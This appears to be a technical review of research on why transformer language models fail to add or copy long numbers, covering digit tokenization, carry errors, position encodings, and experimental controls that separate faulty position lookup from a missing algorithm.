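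GPT-5 also uses tokens of up to three digits, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Its tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 482613 becomes 482 and 613, but 4826 becomes 482 and 6. In GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, the misalignment rate also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle, while the models with single-digit tokens did not show this pattern. Bie and colleagues conclude that tokens of unequal length may make misalignment worse. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so large tokens cannot be the main cause.

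Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had already shown how much the grouping of digits matters. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with and without commas. One of their examples is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| With commas | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

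With commas, each group in the answer has the same place value as the groups that produce it. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. Other separators, such as spaces and hash signs, worked about as well. Adding extra tokens without changing the groups did not help, so the gain did not come from giving the model more steps to compute.

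Without commas, GPT-3.5 did worst on sums whose answer was longer than both numbers, as in this example, getting only 8.25 percent of them right. In almost all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. In the example, the fourth digit is the 3 that begins the token 315. It comes from the 0 at the end of 830, the 2 at the end of 352 and an incoming carry, while the rest of 315 comes from the next pair of tokens. So the model has to combine digits from two pairs of tokens to write one token of the answer.

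Commas do not change the digits or the carries, and accuracy did not depend on how many carries a sum had. So GPT-3.5 had a working method for sums of this size but could not use it when the digit groups did not line up. Its success once they did is better evidence of a faulty index than a shifted answer alone. With commas, it made 25 errors in 1,300 sums. In 24 of these, the last digit of a token, which receives any carry from the next token, was off by one.

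GPT-5 may do better at lengths that are multiples of three because it gets the numbers in the groups that commas would produce. A number of such a length splits into the same groups from the left as from the right. The mismatch between the numbers and the answer does not explain why GPT-5 did better at these lengths. When two random numbers have the same length, the answer is one digit longer about 60 percent of the time, whether or not that length is a multiple of three.

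### How much addition a shifted answer contains

A shifted answer is evidence of a broken position index only to the extent that it contains real addition. To write 179011 in the example above, a model has to add five pairs of mismatched digits and pass on three carries in a row. These are the leading digits of the answer to a 60-digit sum, so they come from the highest columns, where a model with separate rules for each column, counted from the right, would be most likely to lack rules.

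But larger shifts involve less addition. If both numbers have the same length and one moves three places to the left, its first three digits line up with nothing, so only three of the six digits in the test are sums of two digits. With a shift of six or more places, none of them are, and a model could pass by copying the start of one number before going wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o usually shifted by three digits, so a match for them may show correct addition in only three columns.

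Six digits also cannot show whether the model could handle a long carry chain. If a model had both faults, its misaligned answer would count only as misaligned, and its carry errors further along would go unnoticed.

### Do carry errors happen at random?

Bie and colleagues suggest that a model has the same small chance, p, of making an error at each close carry, regardless of what happened at the others. In a sum with n close carries, its chance of making no such error is

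(1 − p)ⁿ

Errors here compound over close carries, while in exact-match scores they compound over digits. A random 20-digit sum has about 4 close carries, and a 100-digit sum has about 20.

To test this, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They kept only answers that were correct or had a close carry error, and chose p to match each model's error rate. This choice makes the overall error rate fit automatically, so the test is where the first error occurs. If errors are independent, the probability of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ.

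The formula often came close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. It fitted worse at the end of the answer, where several models made fewer errors at the last close carry than it predicts. These models were also more accurate on the lowest digits in general, possibly because the last columns have few digits to their right, so there is less to check before deciding on a carry.

If p is small, the model gets most borderline carries right, so it must have some way of working them out. But this test cannot show whether p stays the same in longer sums, because every sum had 15 borderline carries. Comparing 50-digit and 100-digit sums with the same number of borderline carries would show this. If the model made more errors in the longer sums, the likely cause would be trouble finding the digits, since the number of borderline carries would not have changed.

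### Looking only one column ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that language models, which normally write the leading digits first, check only the next column to decide whether to carry. If the digits in that column add up to 9, the carry depends on digits further right, so the model has to guess.

For example, the tens digits in 147 + 293 add up to 13, so a model can compute the answer's hundreds digit, 4, without using the units. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units produce a carry. They do, and the answer is 402, but a model that ignores the units might begin with 3.

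Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, tested on five sets of 100 sums with three-digit numbers, did well on the hundreds digit when the tens digits alone determined whether there was a carry. They struggled on sums such as 246 + 155 = 401 and 256 + 142 = 398, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the carry depends on the ones digits. Llama 3, which reads three digits per token, showed the same weakness on six-digit sums when a carry from the tens had to pass through the hundreds.

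Three-digit sums are common in ordinary text, so untrained positions are unlikely to cause these errors. A model that cannot propagate a carry through one extra column at this length is missing part of the algorithm.

The numerical fit is less convincing than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model which guesses only when the tens digits add up to 9 would get the hundreds digit right 97.4 percent of the time. Gemma scored 97.1 percent without an example in the prompt and 98.0 percent with one, and Mistral scored 94.6 and 97.5 percent. But they treat all totals from 0 to 18 as equally likely. Since 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, guessing on those pairs would give a score of about 95 percent. If Gemma made no other errors on the hundreds digit, it got roughly 70 to 80 percent of those pairs right, which suggests that it had some information from the units.

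A strict one-column rule would get each answer digit wrong about 5 percent of the time, so it would correctly solve only 36 percent of random 20-digit sums and less than 1 percent of 100-digit sums. The models tested had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether larger ones look further ahead.

### Possible causes of a close carry error

A column totals 10 when its two digits add up to 10, or when they add up to 9 and receive a carry. Only the second case is difficult for a model that looks one column ahead, because digits that add up to 10 always produce a carry. Similarly, a total of 9 is difficult for such a model only if the two digits add up to 9 without an incoming carry. Bie and colleagues sorted errors by column total, so their counts mix errors that limited lookahead would explain with errors that it would not.

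Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer another explanation, in which a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units to 12, so the estimate for the carry into the hundreds is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02. A little noise could push this below 1, and the model would lose the carry. In 147 + 293, the estimate is 1.40, which leaves much more room for error.

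A blurred lookup could have a similar effect. Suppose 90 percent of a model's attention goes to the correct column, which adds up to 10, and 10 percent goes to another that adds up to 4. The average is 9.4, which is below 10, so the carry is lost. If the correct column added up to 15 instead, the average would be 13.9 and the carry would remain.

A model that used the wrong column would sometimes carry from a total of 3 or fail to carry from a total of 16. In the models that Bie and colleagues tested, carry errors were much more common at totals of 9 and 10 than at any other total, so using the wrong column is unlikely to be their main cause.

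| Cause | Where wrong carries should occur | Which explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Checking only the next column | Next to columns whose digits add up to 9 | Missing algorithm |
| Noise in the estimate of the carry | Next to any borderline column, including digits that add up to 10 | Neither |
| Attention spread over several columns | Next to borderline columns, more often in longer sums | Broken position index |
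| Looking at the wrong column | Next to columns with any total | Broken position index |

Noise supports neither explanation because the model may have found the right digits and be using a sound procedure, but not precisely enough.

### The same problem with schoolchildren

Education researchers had the same difficulty with pupils' mistakes in the 1970s. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) broke arithmetic down into small procedures and replaced some of them with faulty versions, called bugs. A computer could then work out the answers each bug would produce. A pupil who can subtract may still have a bug that lines numbers up on the left, so that 185 − 13 becomes 185 − 130 and the answer is 55.

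The researchers point out that different bugs can produce the same answer. In their game BUGGY, teachers had to diagnose a simulated pupil. In one session, the pupil answered 13 to 17 + 5. The teachers decided that the pupil was adding the carry to the digit left behind, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. This explained 13, but it predicted 51 for 21 + 39, and the pupil answered 15. The apparent carrying error came from ignoring columns and adding up all the digits, which explains both answers, since 1 + 7 + 5 = 13 and 2 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 15.

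Errors that seem random can be systematic. Whenever a column produced a carry, one boy wrote down the carry and left out the other digit, so that 2975 + 1828 became 3191. His teacher spent much of a school year believing that his arithmetic was erratic. Brown and Van Lehn, in their later work on repair theory, report that BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY had analysed the work of thousands of pupils and helped build a large catalogue of such bugs in subtraction.

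To pass a round of BUGGY, teachers had to answer five new problems exactly as the pupil would. Few diagnoses of language models meet this standard. Bie and colleagues' classes describe an answer after the model has given it, but do not predict which sums it will get wrong. The error that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5 comes closer, because one can predict from the lengths of the numbers and the answer alone that the fourth digit will probably be wrong.

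## What happens when positions change but the problem does not?

Lengthening a sum changes the positions of the digits, the distances between them, the length of the input and the number of columns all at once. To separate these changes, researchers can take a problem that the model solves and move it to different positions. If the model fails after the move, the new layout must be responsible, because the digits and the carries are the same.

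### Four ways to move a sum

Suppose a model trained on three-digit sums gets 826 + 357 = 1183 right but fails on 4826 + 1357. An experimenter could number the tokens of the shorter sum from 51 instead of 1, add spaces or other filler before it or between the two numbers, or write both numbers with a leading zero.

| Input | Positions of the units digits | Distance between them | Tokens before the answer | Columns |
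|---|---|---|---|---|
| 826+357= | 3 and 7 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| The same tokens, numbered from 51 | 53 and 57 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Ten filler tokens, then 826+357= | 13 and 17 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| One filler token between + and 357 | 3 and 8 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 0826+0357= | 4 and 9 | 5 | 10 | 4, one of them all zeros |
| 4826+1357= | 4 and 9 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

The leading zeros give the short sum the same layout as the long one. A single filler token between the numbers reproduces only the distances the model has to look back. To write each of the last three digits of 1183, the model normally has to look back 8 tokens for the matching digit of the first number and 4 for that of the second. With the filler token, the distances are 9 and 4, as in 4826 + 1357 = 6183.

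The possible faults predict different results:

| Test | General procedure, index tied to position numbers | General procedure, index tied to distances | Working index, no rule for a fourth column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Filler in front | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Filler between the numbers | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Leading zeros | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4826 + 1357 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

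With rotary encoding, position affects attention only through the distance between tokens. Numbering the positions from a higher value therefore changes nothing, so passing that test is no evidence. Putting filler before the sum also preserves the distances between the sum's tokens, but the filler tokens compete for attention.

A model with separate rules for each column can fail the same tests as a model whose index is tied to position numbers. If the position number determines which rule the model uses, moving the sum makes it apply the wrong rule or none, even though the sum has no new columns. Failure on a moved sum shows that a change of position is enough to break the model, but not that the model has a general procedure.

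The leading-zero test can also miss a broken position index. In 0826 + 0357 the thousands column contains only zeros, so a model that cannot find the thousands digits can still correctly write the carried 1. It could then pass this test but fail on 4826 + 1357 only because of its index. This is less likely in a rotary model, because all four columns use the same two distances. A model that finds the lower three pairs of digits should also find the fourth.

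### Sentences at shifted positions

The later-start test became known through work on language. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) gave language models the same sentences numbered from different starting positions, which they call a phase shift. The models, from the GPT-2, OPT, BART and RoBERTa families, all use learned absolute position embeddings. Every shifted position was within the models' normal input range, so untrained position vectors could not explain a failure.

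One test checked whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Every model except RoBERTa did much worse when the sentences' starting position was shifted. For GPT-2, more than 70 percent of the sentences had their lowest perplexity when they started at the usual position.

The researchers also tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six tasks, such as answering science questions. Without solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on most tasks fell sharply as the starting position increased. With five examples it fell less, by between 2 and 40 percent. Accuracy fell more in larger models than in smaller ones, but the effect was erratic, and many prompts worked best at a shifted position.

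In another experiment, models fine-tuned on sentences that started at one position performed worse whenever the test sentences started at a different one.

The models could handle these sentences at the usual position, so the failures do not show that they lacked the grammar. But the shift changed more than the position numbers. In pretraining, a word at position 100 normally has a long stretch of text before it, while in this test it had almost none. The first version of the test also moved a special token that normally marks the start of the input. Leaving that token in its usual place improved the results of the models that use it, and putting an end-of-sentence token before the sentence improved them further. So part of the original drop came from the unusual start of the input.

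*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to link sensitivity to shifts with failure on longer inputs. Its example task is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. For any length n, the paper constructs a transformer that depends on absolute positions, is always right on inputs of up to n/2 tokens, and fails at length n. Another transformer, which works the same way at every position, succeeds at all lengths. Accuracy on short inputs cannot distinguish these two transformers, but shifting the same input to different positions might.

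### Zeros and spaces in arithmetic

In arithmetic, researchers have more often changed the positions of problems during training than in tests. Shen and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters to multiply numbers of up to five digits. It correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers 1 percent of the time in ordinary notation, and 59 percent of the time when the researchers padded all the numbers with zeros to a common length.

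The padding hardly changed the five-digit problems, which were already full length. It mainly moved the digits of shorter training problems into the same positions as those of longer ones. The model could then use what it learned from short problems on long ones, which suggests that differences in layout had been a large part of the difficulty.

Duan and colleagues found with padded addition that a fixed layout does not help once the numbers outgrow it. Shen and colleagues instead put random spaces between the characters, so that the model could not rely on finding digits at fixed positions. Models trained on sums of up to ten digits without these spaces left out digits on longer sums and wrote only ten steps of working. Models trained with the spaces could handle one more digit.

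*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* tests a small model with learned absolute position embeddings by adding leading zeros to familiar two-digit sums. The model fails on the sums in this new layout.

### New distances in a context of fixed length

According to Nevermann and Gros, a model may fail on a longer input because it "can't handle unseen positions" or because it "can't handle unseen token dependencies", meaning that the tokens it has to connect are an unfamiliar distance apart. Longer inputs normally combine the two problems, so they tested the second on its own by keeping every input at 256 tokens and changing only the distance.

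Each input consisted mostly of random numbers, one token per number, and contained two identical markers. At the second marker, the model had to write out the ten tokens that came before the first. The delay between the markers ranged from 15 to 25 tokens in training and went up to 120 in testing. In a second version, the model had to copy only the even numbers, in their original order.

Eight-layer transformers with rotary encoding, ALiBi or no position encoding (NoPE) all did well at the trained delays. At other delays, NoPE did best and rotary encoding did worst. Unseen rotation angles cannot explain the rotary model's failure, because its training inputs contained tokens at all these distances.

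The rotary models of Singh and colleagues used a fixed-distance rule perfectly on rows three times as long as those in training. That result does not conflict with this one, because their task never required a new distance.

In delayed copying, the model has to look back ten tokens further than the delay, which means 25 to 35 tokens in training and 70 when the delay is 60. A rotary head that has learned to look back 30 tokens will do so anywhere in the input, as Singh and colleagues prove, so it will read the wrong token at a delay of 60. Training probably makes this worse, because tokens 70 places back were present but never the ones to copy, so the model learned to ignore them.

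A better method, independent of the delay, would be to find the earlier marker, work out how many tokens the model has already copied, and count from there. Nevermann and Gros suggest a method like this and suspect that the models have trouble computing the distance between the markers.

ALiBi's results suggest that some models do more than look back a fixed distance. In the one-layer models of Singh and colleagues, a head with ALiBi could find the previous token, but its accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.13 when the target was two places back, because ALiBi always biases attention towards the nearest tokens. The ALiBi models of Nevermann and Gros still learned delayed copying, so they must have combined several layers or matched token content. Rotary encoding may do worse at new delays because it lets models learn a simpler solution, a set of fixed distances that covers all the trained delays.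 Nevermann and Gros did not examine the models' attention, so this explanation is untested.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a diagnosis. They trained one model on full copying at delays of 15 to 25 and on copying only even numbers at delays of 45 to 55. With NoPE and ALiBi, full copying improved at delays around 45 to 55, where the model had been trained only to copy even numbers. The model could already copy, so it had probably lacked a way to find tokens at those delays. But full copying also got worse at the delays it was trained on. With rotary encoding, full copying improved little at the longer delays and did not get worse at its own.

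Training on more delays improved the models' performance on delays they had not seen in training, but the gain was less than proportional to the number of delays trained on. A wider training range therefore did not teach the models a rule that works at every distance.

NoPE's lead may come partly from matching repeated tokens rather than from tracking distance better. The test supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, so after the first copied token, a model could find an earlier place where the last two tokens occurred together and write the token that followed them. This works at any delay. The reported results are also the best of five runs, though the researchers found only minor differences between runs, and small NoPE models had trouble even at the trained delays.

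For addition problems, the closest equivalent would be filler between the two numbers. If a rotary model added three-digit numbers correctly but failed with one extra token between them, it would have the same weakness, even though the problem had no new digit columns.

### Longer inputs without new addresses

Conversely, an experiment can lengthen the input without testing any new position. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) gave models a row of symbols followed by an address, a single token that stands for a position in the row. Each model had to write the symbol at that position.

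They trained models on rows of 8 to 32 symbols and tested them on rows of up to 256, but every address in both training and testing was between 0 and 19. The longer rows only added symbols that the models were never asked about. If the addresses had grown with the rows, a model could have failed simply because it had never seen the token for address 200. Nogueira and colleagues had this problem with the column labels in their sixty-digit sums.

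Some models, including ones with the original sine and cosine encoding, succeeded at every length up to 256. Only one run out of five had to succeed for a model to count. Still, such a success shows that adding 224 symbols does not by itself prevent a model from finding a familiar position.

The design removes new addresses but still introduces new distances. Address 7 is 13 tokens before the end of the input in a row of 20 symbols and 249 tokens before it in a row of 256. Its position from the start stays the same, which suits an absolute encoding. A relative encoding suits the task of Singh and colleagues, where the target is always the same distance from the end. In both experiments, a position encoding that directly represents the constant quantity did well. Addition in ordinary notation has no such quantity, since the position from the start and the distance from the end both change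 as the numbers grow.

The same idea could work for addition. A researcher could train a model on sums of up to 20 digits and on questions about single digits of their answers, then give it two 30-digit numbers and ask for one of the lowest 20 digits of their sum. Those digits do not depend on anything to their left, so the ten extra columns would lengthen the input without adding to the calculation. If the model failed, the reason could not be a missing rule for column 21.

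Scoring the low-order digits of ordinary answers is a rough version of this test. The models in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* would pass it, because they got the lowest four or five digits of longer sums right.

### Unfamiliar filler

All these tests can introduce something new besides the position. If a model has never seen a space inside a sum, it may fail because of the space. Leading zeros are unusual too, and they make the answer format ambiguous. For 0426 + 0357, a model could write 783 or 0783, and exact-match scoring accepts only one.

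Putting the filler in front of the sum provides a control. For a rotary model, ten filler tokens in front are as unfamiliar as ten between the numbers, and attention is spread over just as many tokens, but only filler between the numbers changes the distances within the sum. If the model fails only when the filler is between the numbers, the distances are the likely cause. For a model with absolute embeddings, starting the position numbering later moves the sum without any filler, so comparing this with filler in front shows how much harm the filler itself does.

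Experimenters can also make the filler familiar by including it in training. Altabaa and colleagues did this with leading zeros. Their models added binary numbers drawn at random from all values of a given length, so half the numbers began with a zero. After training on up to 32 bits, none of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding could add at every tested length up to 256 bits. So familiar zeros were not enough, although in a separate experiment their models struggled with long sums even at the length they had trained on.

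### Random offsets in training

The opposite problem arises when training already includes the change that the test makes. *SHAPE* (2021) describes a method that shifts all position numbers in each training input by the same random amount. Transformers trained this way learn to ignore the shift, so they should pass a later-start test.

For addition, passing an offset test is weak evidence that a model has learned a general algorithm. Suppose training includes three-digit sums that start at every position from 1 to 100. The model then has a trained vector for each position and can learn to add three-digit numbers anywhere in that range. But every sum it sees has three columns, and the distances between tokens are always those of a three-digit sum. A model with a separate rule for each of the three columns, selected by distance from the equals sign, would pass every offset test and still have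 no rule for a fourth column.

The plain-addition models of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues failed on longer sums despite random position shifts in training. When Zhou and colleagues added random spaces to the training data for their 100-digit experiments, accuracy on longer sums still varied widely between runs.

Random offsets can do more when the position number stands for a column. In the encoding of McLeish and colleagues, the count restarts at each number, so digits in the same column get the same label, and training adds a random offset to these labels. A 20-digit sum might have the labels 81 to 100, which lets the model practise with labels it will need for the higher columns of longer sums. With offsets of up to 101, the highest label in a 20-digit sum is 120, and McLeish and colleagues report that a model trained this way could add 120-digit numbers. With larger offsets and training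 sums of up to 30 or 40 digits, their models handled numbers up to 6.8 times as long as those in training.

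## Can a copying task test position lookup on its own?

To copy a 30-digit number, a model has to find each digit in turn, but it doesn't have to add or carry. Copying therefore seems to test the position index alone. If a model copies 30-digit numbers perfectly but cannot add them, its lookup seems to work, and the fault must be in its procedure for adding. If it can do neither, faulty lookup becomes the most likely cause.

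This argument holds only if copying depends on position, copying involves no calculation of its own, and a model finds digits the same way when it copies as when it adds. There are reasons to doubt each of these.

### Copying by matching context

As in delayed copying, a model can copy a number by matching repeated tokens instead of keeping track of positions. Suppose it is copying 48261357 and has written 482. It can search the input for 482 and write the digit that follows, which is 6. It can then search for 826 and write 1. This works at any length, as long as no run of three digits repeats. In 48264821, the run 482 is followed once by 6 and once by 1, so the search gives two answers.

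Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a transformer with two layers can copy in this way. Its chance of making a mistake is lower than the chance that some run of n tokens occurs twice in the input. For a random string of L tokens, drawn from D different ones, that chance is less than

L² / Dⁿ

For a random 30-digit number and runs of five digits, this limit is 30² / 10⁵, or 0.9 percent. The method is much less reliable on a string of 100 zeros and ones, because only 32 different runs of five are possible, so some must occur more than once.

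Trained models appear to use this method too. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. The best one copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly. It used Hard-ALiBi, an encoding in which some attention heads can attend only to the last few tokens, while others attend to the whole input with no position signal. When the researchers planted a repeated run of letters in each test string, runs of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell with runs of five or more. A program that copied by perfect five-letter matching gave similar results.

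A model may therefore copy random strings without position lookup, even when they are twenty times as long as those in training. This method does not work for addition in ordinary notation, because the answer does not normally appear in the input. When a model adding 4826 and 1357 has written the 61 of 6183, there is no earlier 61 to search for, so it has to find the digits it needs by position.

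### Repeated patterns at a fixed length

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, distinguish context-based copying, just described, from position-based copying, in which the model works out the index of the next token and retrieves the token at that index. In June 2026 they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on strings of two symbols, each encoded as one token. The strings had between 128 and 4,095 symbols, well within the models' input limits. Every model's accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50 percent. Thinking mode was off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set to low for Gemini, so those three models had little or no chance to write out intermediate steps.

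Many of these strings were full of repeats, so length alone may not explain the errors. In another test, the researchers kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the repetition. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols to fill the string, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability between 2 and 30 percent. With four-symbol blocks, 92 percent stay intact at a flip rate of 2 percent, but only 32 percent do at a rate of 25 percent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied less accurately when more blocks were intact.

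This test changes only the content and keeps the positions the same, which is the opposite of moving a sum to new positions. A purely position-based method would work equally well on all these strings, so the models must rely partly on content. They may not all be matching context, though. A model could also look up the correct symbol but then write the other one, because the repeating pattern makes the other symbol more likely.

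Wen and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on strings of up to 100 symbols. Models trained on uniformly random strings copied such strings perfectly but did badly on more repetitive ones. When the training strings contained the two symbols in unequal proportions, and so had more repeats, the models copied every kind of string almost perfectly at the trained lengths. But they failed on longer strings, whether they used rotary encoding, ALiBi, no position encoding or a mixture. It seems that repetitive training strings forced the models to use position, but in a way that did not extend to new lengths.

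### The calculation inside copying

If a single separator follows an n-digit number, a model that copies the number by position has to look back n tokens for each digit. This distance stays the same throughout the copy but, like the distances in a sum, changes with the length of the number, so the model has to work out the length before it can find any digit.

Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant position encoding can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. An encoding is shift-invariant if shifting the whole input changes nothing, which is true of rotary encoding, ALiBi and NoPE. In a single layer, the query depends only on the current token. After the model writes a 1, its query is therefore the same whether the string has three symbols or five, even though the next symbol to copy is a different distance back.

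According to a second proof, two layers with rotary encoding are enough to copy a string. The first layer can locate a token relative to fixed markers around the string, and the second can use that position to find the symbol to copy. The architecture allows a correct solution, so when larger models fail to copy, the cause is probably what they learned in training.

Copying requires arithmetic on positions, though not on digits. A model that fails on long strings may lack a general way to calculate how far to look back. That calculation is most of the copying procedure, so a missing algorithm and a broken position index are hard to tell apart. In an addition task, the same fault would still count as a broken position index.

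Attention maps of a small rotary model give an example of this kind of failure. The model had two heads in its first layer and one in its second, and was trained on strings of up to 100 symbols. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the string, which would help the model determine its position, and some went to tokens at a fixed distance, which is typical of context matching. The second-layer head attended to the correct symbols but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby.

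On a longer string, attention to the markers became patchy once the copy passed the trained length, and eventually broke down. A failing position index should produce this pattern. However, the attention maps come from individual failed examples and don't establish that the change in attention caused the errors.

### Giving each token a row and a column

Wen and colleagues designed an encoding called 2D-RoPE to make position-based copying easier to learn. It gives each token a row number and a column number. The column number goes up by one with each token. After a line break, the row number goes up by one and the column number returns to zero. Half of each query and key rotates according to the row and the other half according to the column, so attention scores depend on both the row distance and the column distance between tokens.

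If the original string and its copy are on successive lines, the next symbol to copy is always one row up and a fixed number of columns across, whatever the string's length, so a single layer can find it. After training on strings of up to 100 symbols, one-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied strings more than 1,000 times as long without error, and 12-layer models did the same for strings up to 100 times as long.

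The researchers also pretrained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. At twice that length, the largest model with 2D-RoPE copied every string correctly, while the same model with ordinary rotary encoding got 26.8 percent right. At eight times the fine-tuning length, the 2D-RoPE model got 61.8 percent right and the other got none. The two models did about equally well on tests of common-sense reasoning.

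Copying involves no digits to combine, so this result is good evidence that a poor position signal caused the rotary models' failure. The benefit of 2D-RoPE depends on line breaks, though. With another character as the separator, it works much like ordinary rotary encoding and loses most of its advantage. Auto-2D-RoPE, a variant that learns the row and column numbers, still copied longer strings in that format.

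### When copying and addition both fail

A model that can neither copy nor add long numbers may still have a working position lookup. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and T5 on both tasks in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*. With four examples in its prompt, GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but it had trouble copying more than 30 repetitions of the same digit. T5, fine-tuned on random numbers of up to five digits, copied random seven-digit numbers almost perfectly but correctly copied only 78 percent of numbers such as 22222.

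These five-digit numbers were no longer than those in training, so copying can fail even at positions seen in training. In one error, T5 shortened the run 606065 to 6065. Context matching would explain this, because 606 occurs twice in that run, once before a 0 and once before a 5.

Index hints, which turned 222 into A2B2C2, raised T5's accuracy on repeated digits to 100 percent at the trained lengths and helped on longer numbers too. Similar labels helped with addition but did not solve the problem. In one version, T5 wrote out its working and labeled every digit to show where it came from. It got all sums of up to five digits right and all sums of six to ten digits wrong. On a six-digit sum, it added five columns and then wrote the answer. A model that always stops after five digits would fail to copy or add longer numbers, even if it could find and add every digit.

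Qian and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on addition without making it do the arithmetic. GPT-3 chose the digits for each step, and a program added them. Accuracy on longer sums improved greatly but still declined as the numbers grew. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to GPT-3 copying the wrong tokens into the program.

They then used a cursor to keep the model's place, so the model only had to write a repeating series of commands to move the cursor left, check whether it had reached the end, and add the digits there. After 15 examples with up to five digits, both GPT-3 and T5 got every sum right at up to 30 digits. Comparing GPT-3's results with and without the cursor gives better evidence of a lookup problem than copying does, because GPT-3 had to find the same digits that addition needs. But its success with the cursor does not show that it had learned to add, since the program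 did the adding and carrying.

### Different lookups for different tasks

Copying may also require the model to look in different places than addition does. When both numbers and the answer are in ordinary order, copying the second number uses the same distances that addition uses to find that number's digits, while copying the first uses longer ones. If only the answer is written backwards, the distance changes from one digit to the next, so reversing a number is a closer control than copying it.

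A model that can copy a sequence may be unable to reverse one. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-3 did not generalize well to reversing lists of more than 20 items, although it could copy 80 random digits. The reversal task used nouns instead of digits, so the comparison is not exact.

*Extrapolation by Association* also included copying in its experiments on transfer between tasks. In the main addition experiments, six-layer rotary models were trained on sums of up to 16 digits, with all the numbers reversed, alongside related tasks of up to 32 digits. When the longer task was subtraction, the best models could also add numbers well beyond 16 digits. The same happened when the longer tasks were adding without carries and marking where the carries occur. It did not happen when the longer task was copying the first number, in the same layout as a sum.

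These results don't show that the models could find the digits and only lacked practice in adding them. Copying the first number gives no practice in finding the second, and a model can copy random digits by matching context. The study's experiments on strings support the point about matching context. Models learned to copy longer strings if they also practised finding a given piece of text and writing the character that followed it. Practice at reversing strings, which depends on position, did not help them copy longer ones.

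The researchers also examined whether the tasks shared attention heads. They replaced the output of each of the 36 heads in turn with its average and measured the drop in accuracy to map which heads mattered for each task. During training, the maps for addition and subtraction became more alike when the models' performance on longer sums came closer to their performance on longer subtractions. They found no such relationship for addition and copying. These are correlations, so sharing heads could be either a cause or a result of the improvement. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model uses the same lookup to copy as it does to add.

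### A ladder of controls for addition

A better control would get from copying to addition in small steps. Suppose a model trains on addition and several simpler tasks, always with numbers of up to 20 digits, and then attempts all of them with 30 digits. With shorter numbers, the tasks look like this:

| Task | Example | Correct answer | What failure suggests if the model passes the tasks above |
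|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a string of repeated digits | 7777 | 7777 | It loses its place within a number, or it copies by matching context |
| Return the k-th digit from the right | Third digit of 4826 | 8 | It cannot count columns from the units |
| Return both digits of column k | Third column of 4826 and 1357 | 8 and 3 | It cannot line up two numbers |
| Add without carries | 4826 and 1357 | 5173 | It can find the digits but has no rule for adding them in that column |
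| Ordinary addition | 4826 + 1357 | 6183 | It cannot carry, or cannot find where a carry starts |

The copying test should include strings in which one digit differs from the rest, such as 7777377. A model could copy 30 sevens by counting them and writing that many, without finding any particular one. The different digit makes the model keep track of its place. If that digit appears one column too early in the copy, the model has probably skipped a digit.

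A model can fail this test even if the position index it uses for addition works, because it may copy by matching context and add by position. Asking for a single digit avoids this problem because the model has no earlier part of its answer to match. If it fails here too, a faulty position index is much more likely.

However, a request for column 25 would be new to the model, so the experimenter could mark the column with a second number instead. For example, given 4826 and 0100, the model would return 8, the digit in the same column as the 1. Questions about the lowest 20 columns of 30-digit numbers would again test whether the extra length alone is the problem.

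Asking the model for both digits of a column tests whether it can line up the two numbers. In the example, an answer of 8 and 5 would mean that it copied the correct digit from the first number but took the second digit from one column too far to the right, so its index would work within one number but fail across the two.

The strongest evidence for a missing algorithm would be a model that returns both digits of column 25 correctly but cannot add them there, even without carries. Position-specific rules would produce this result. If the model can add without carries but fails at ordinary addition, the problem is probably carrying. Sums with long carry chains within the trained lengths could then help show whether the model fails at the carry rule or at finding the carry.

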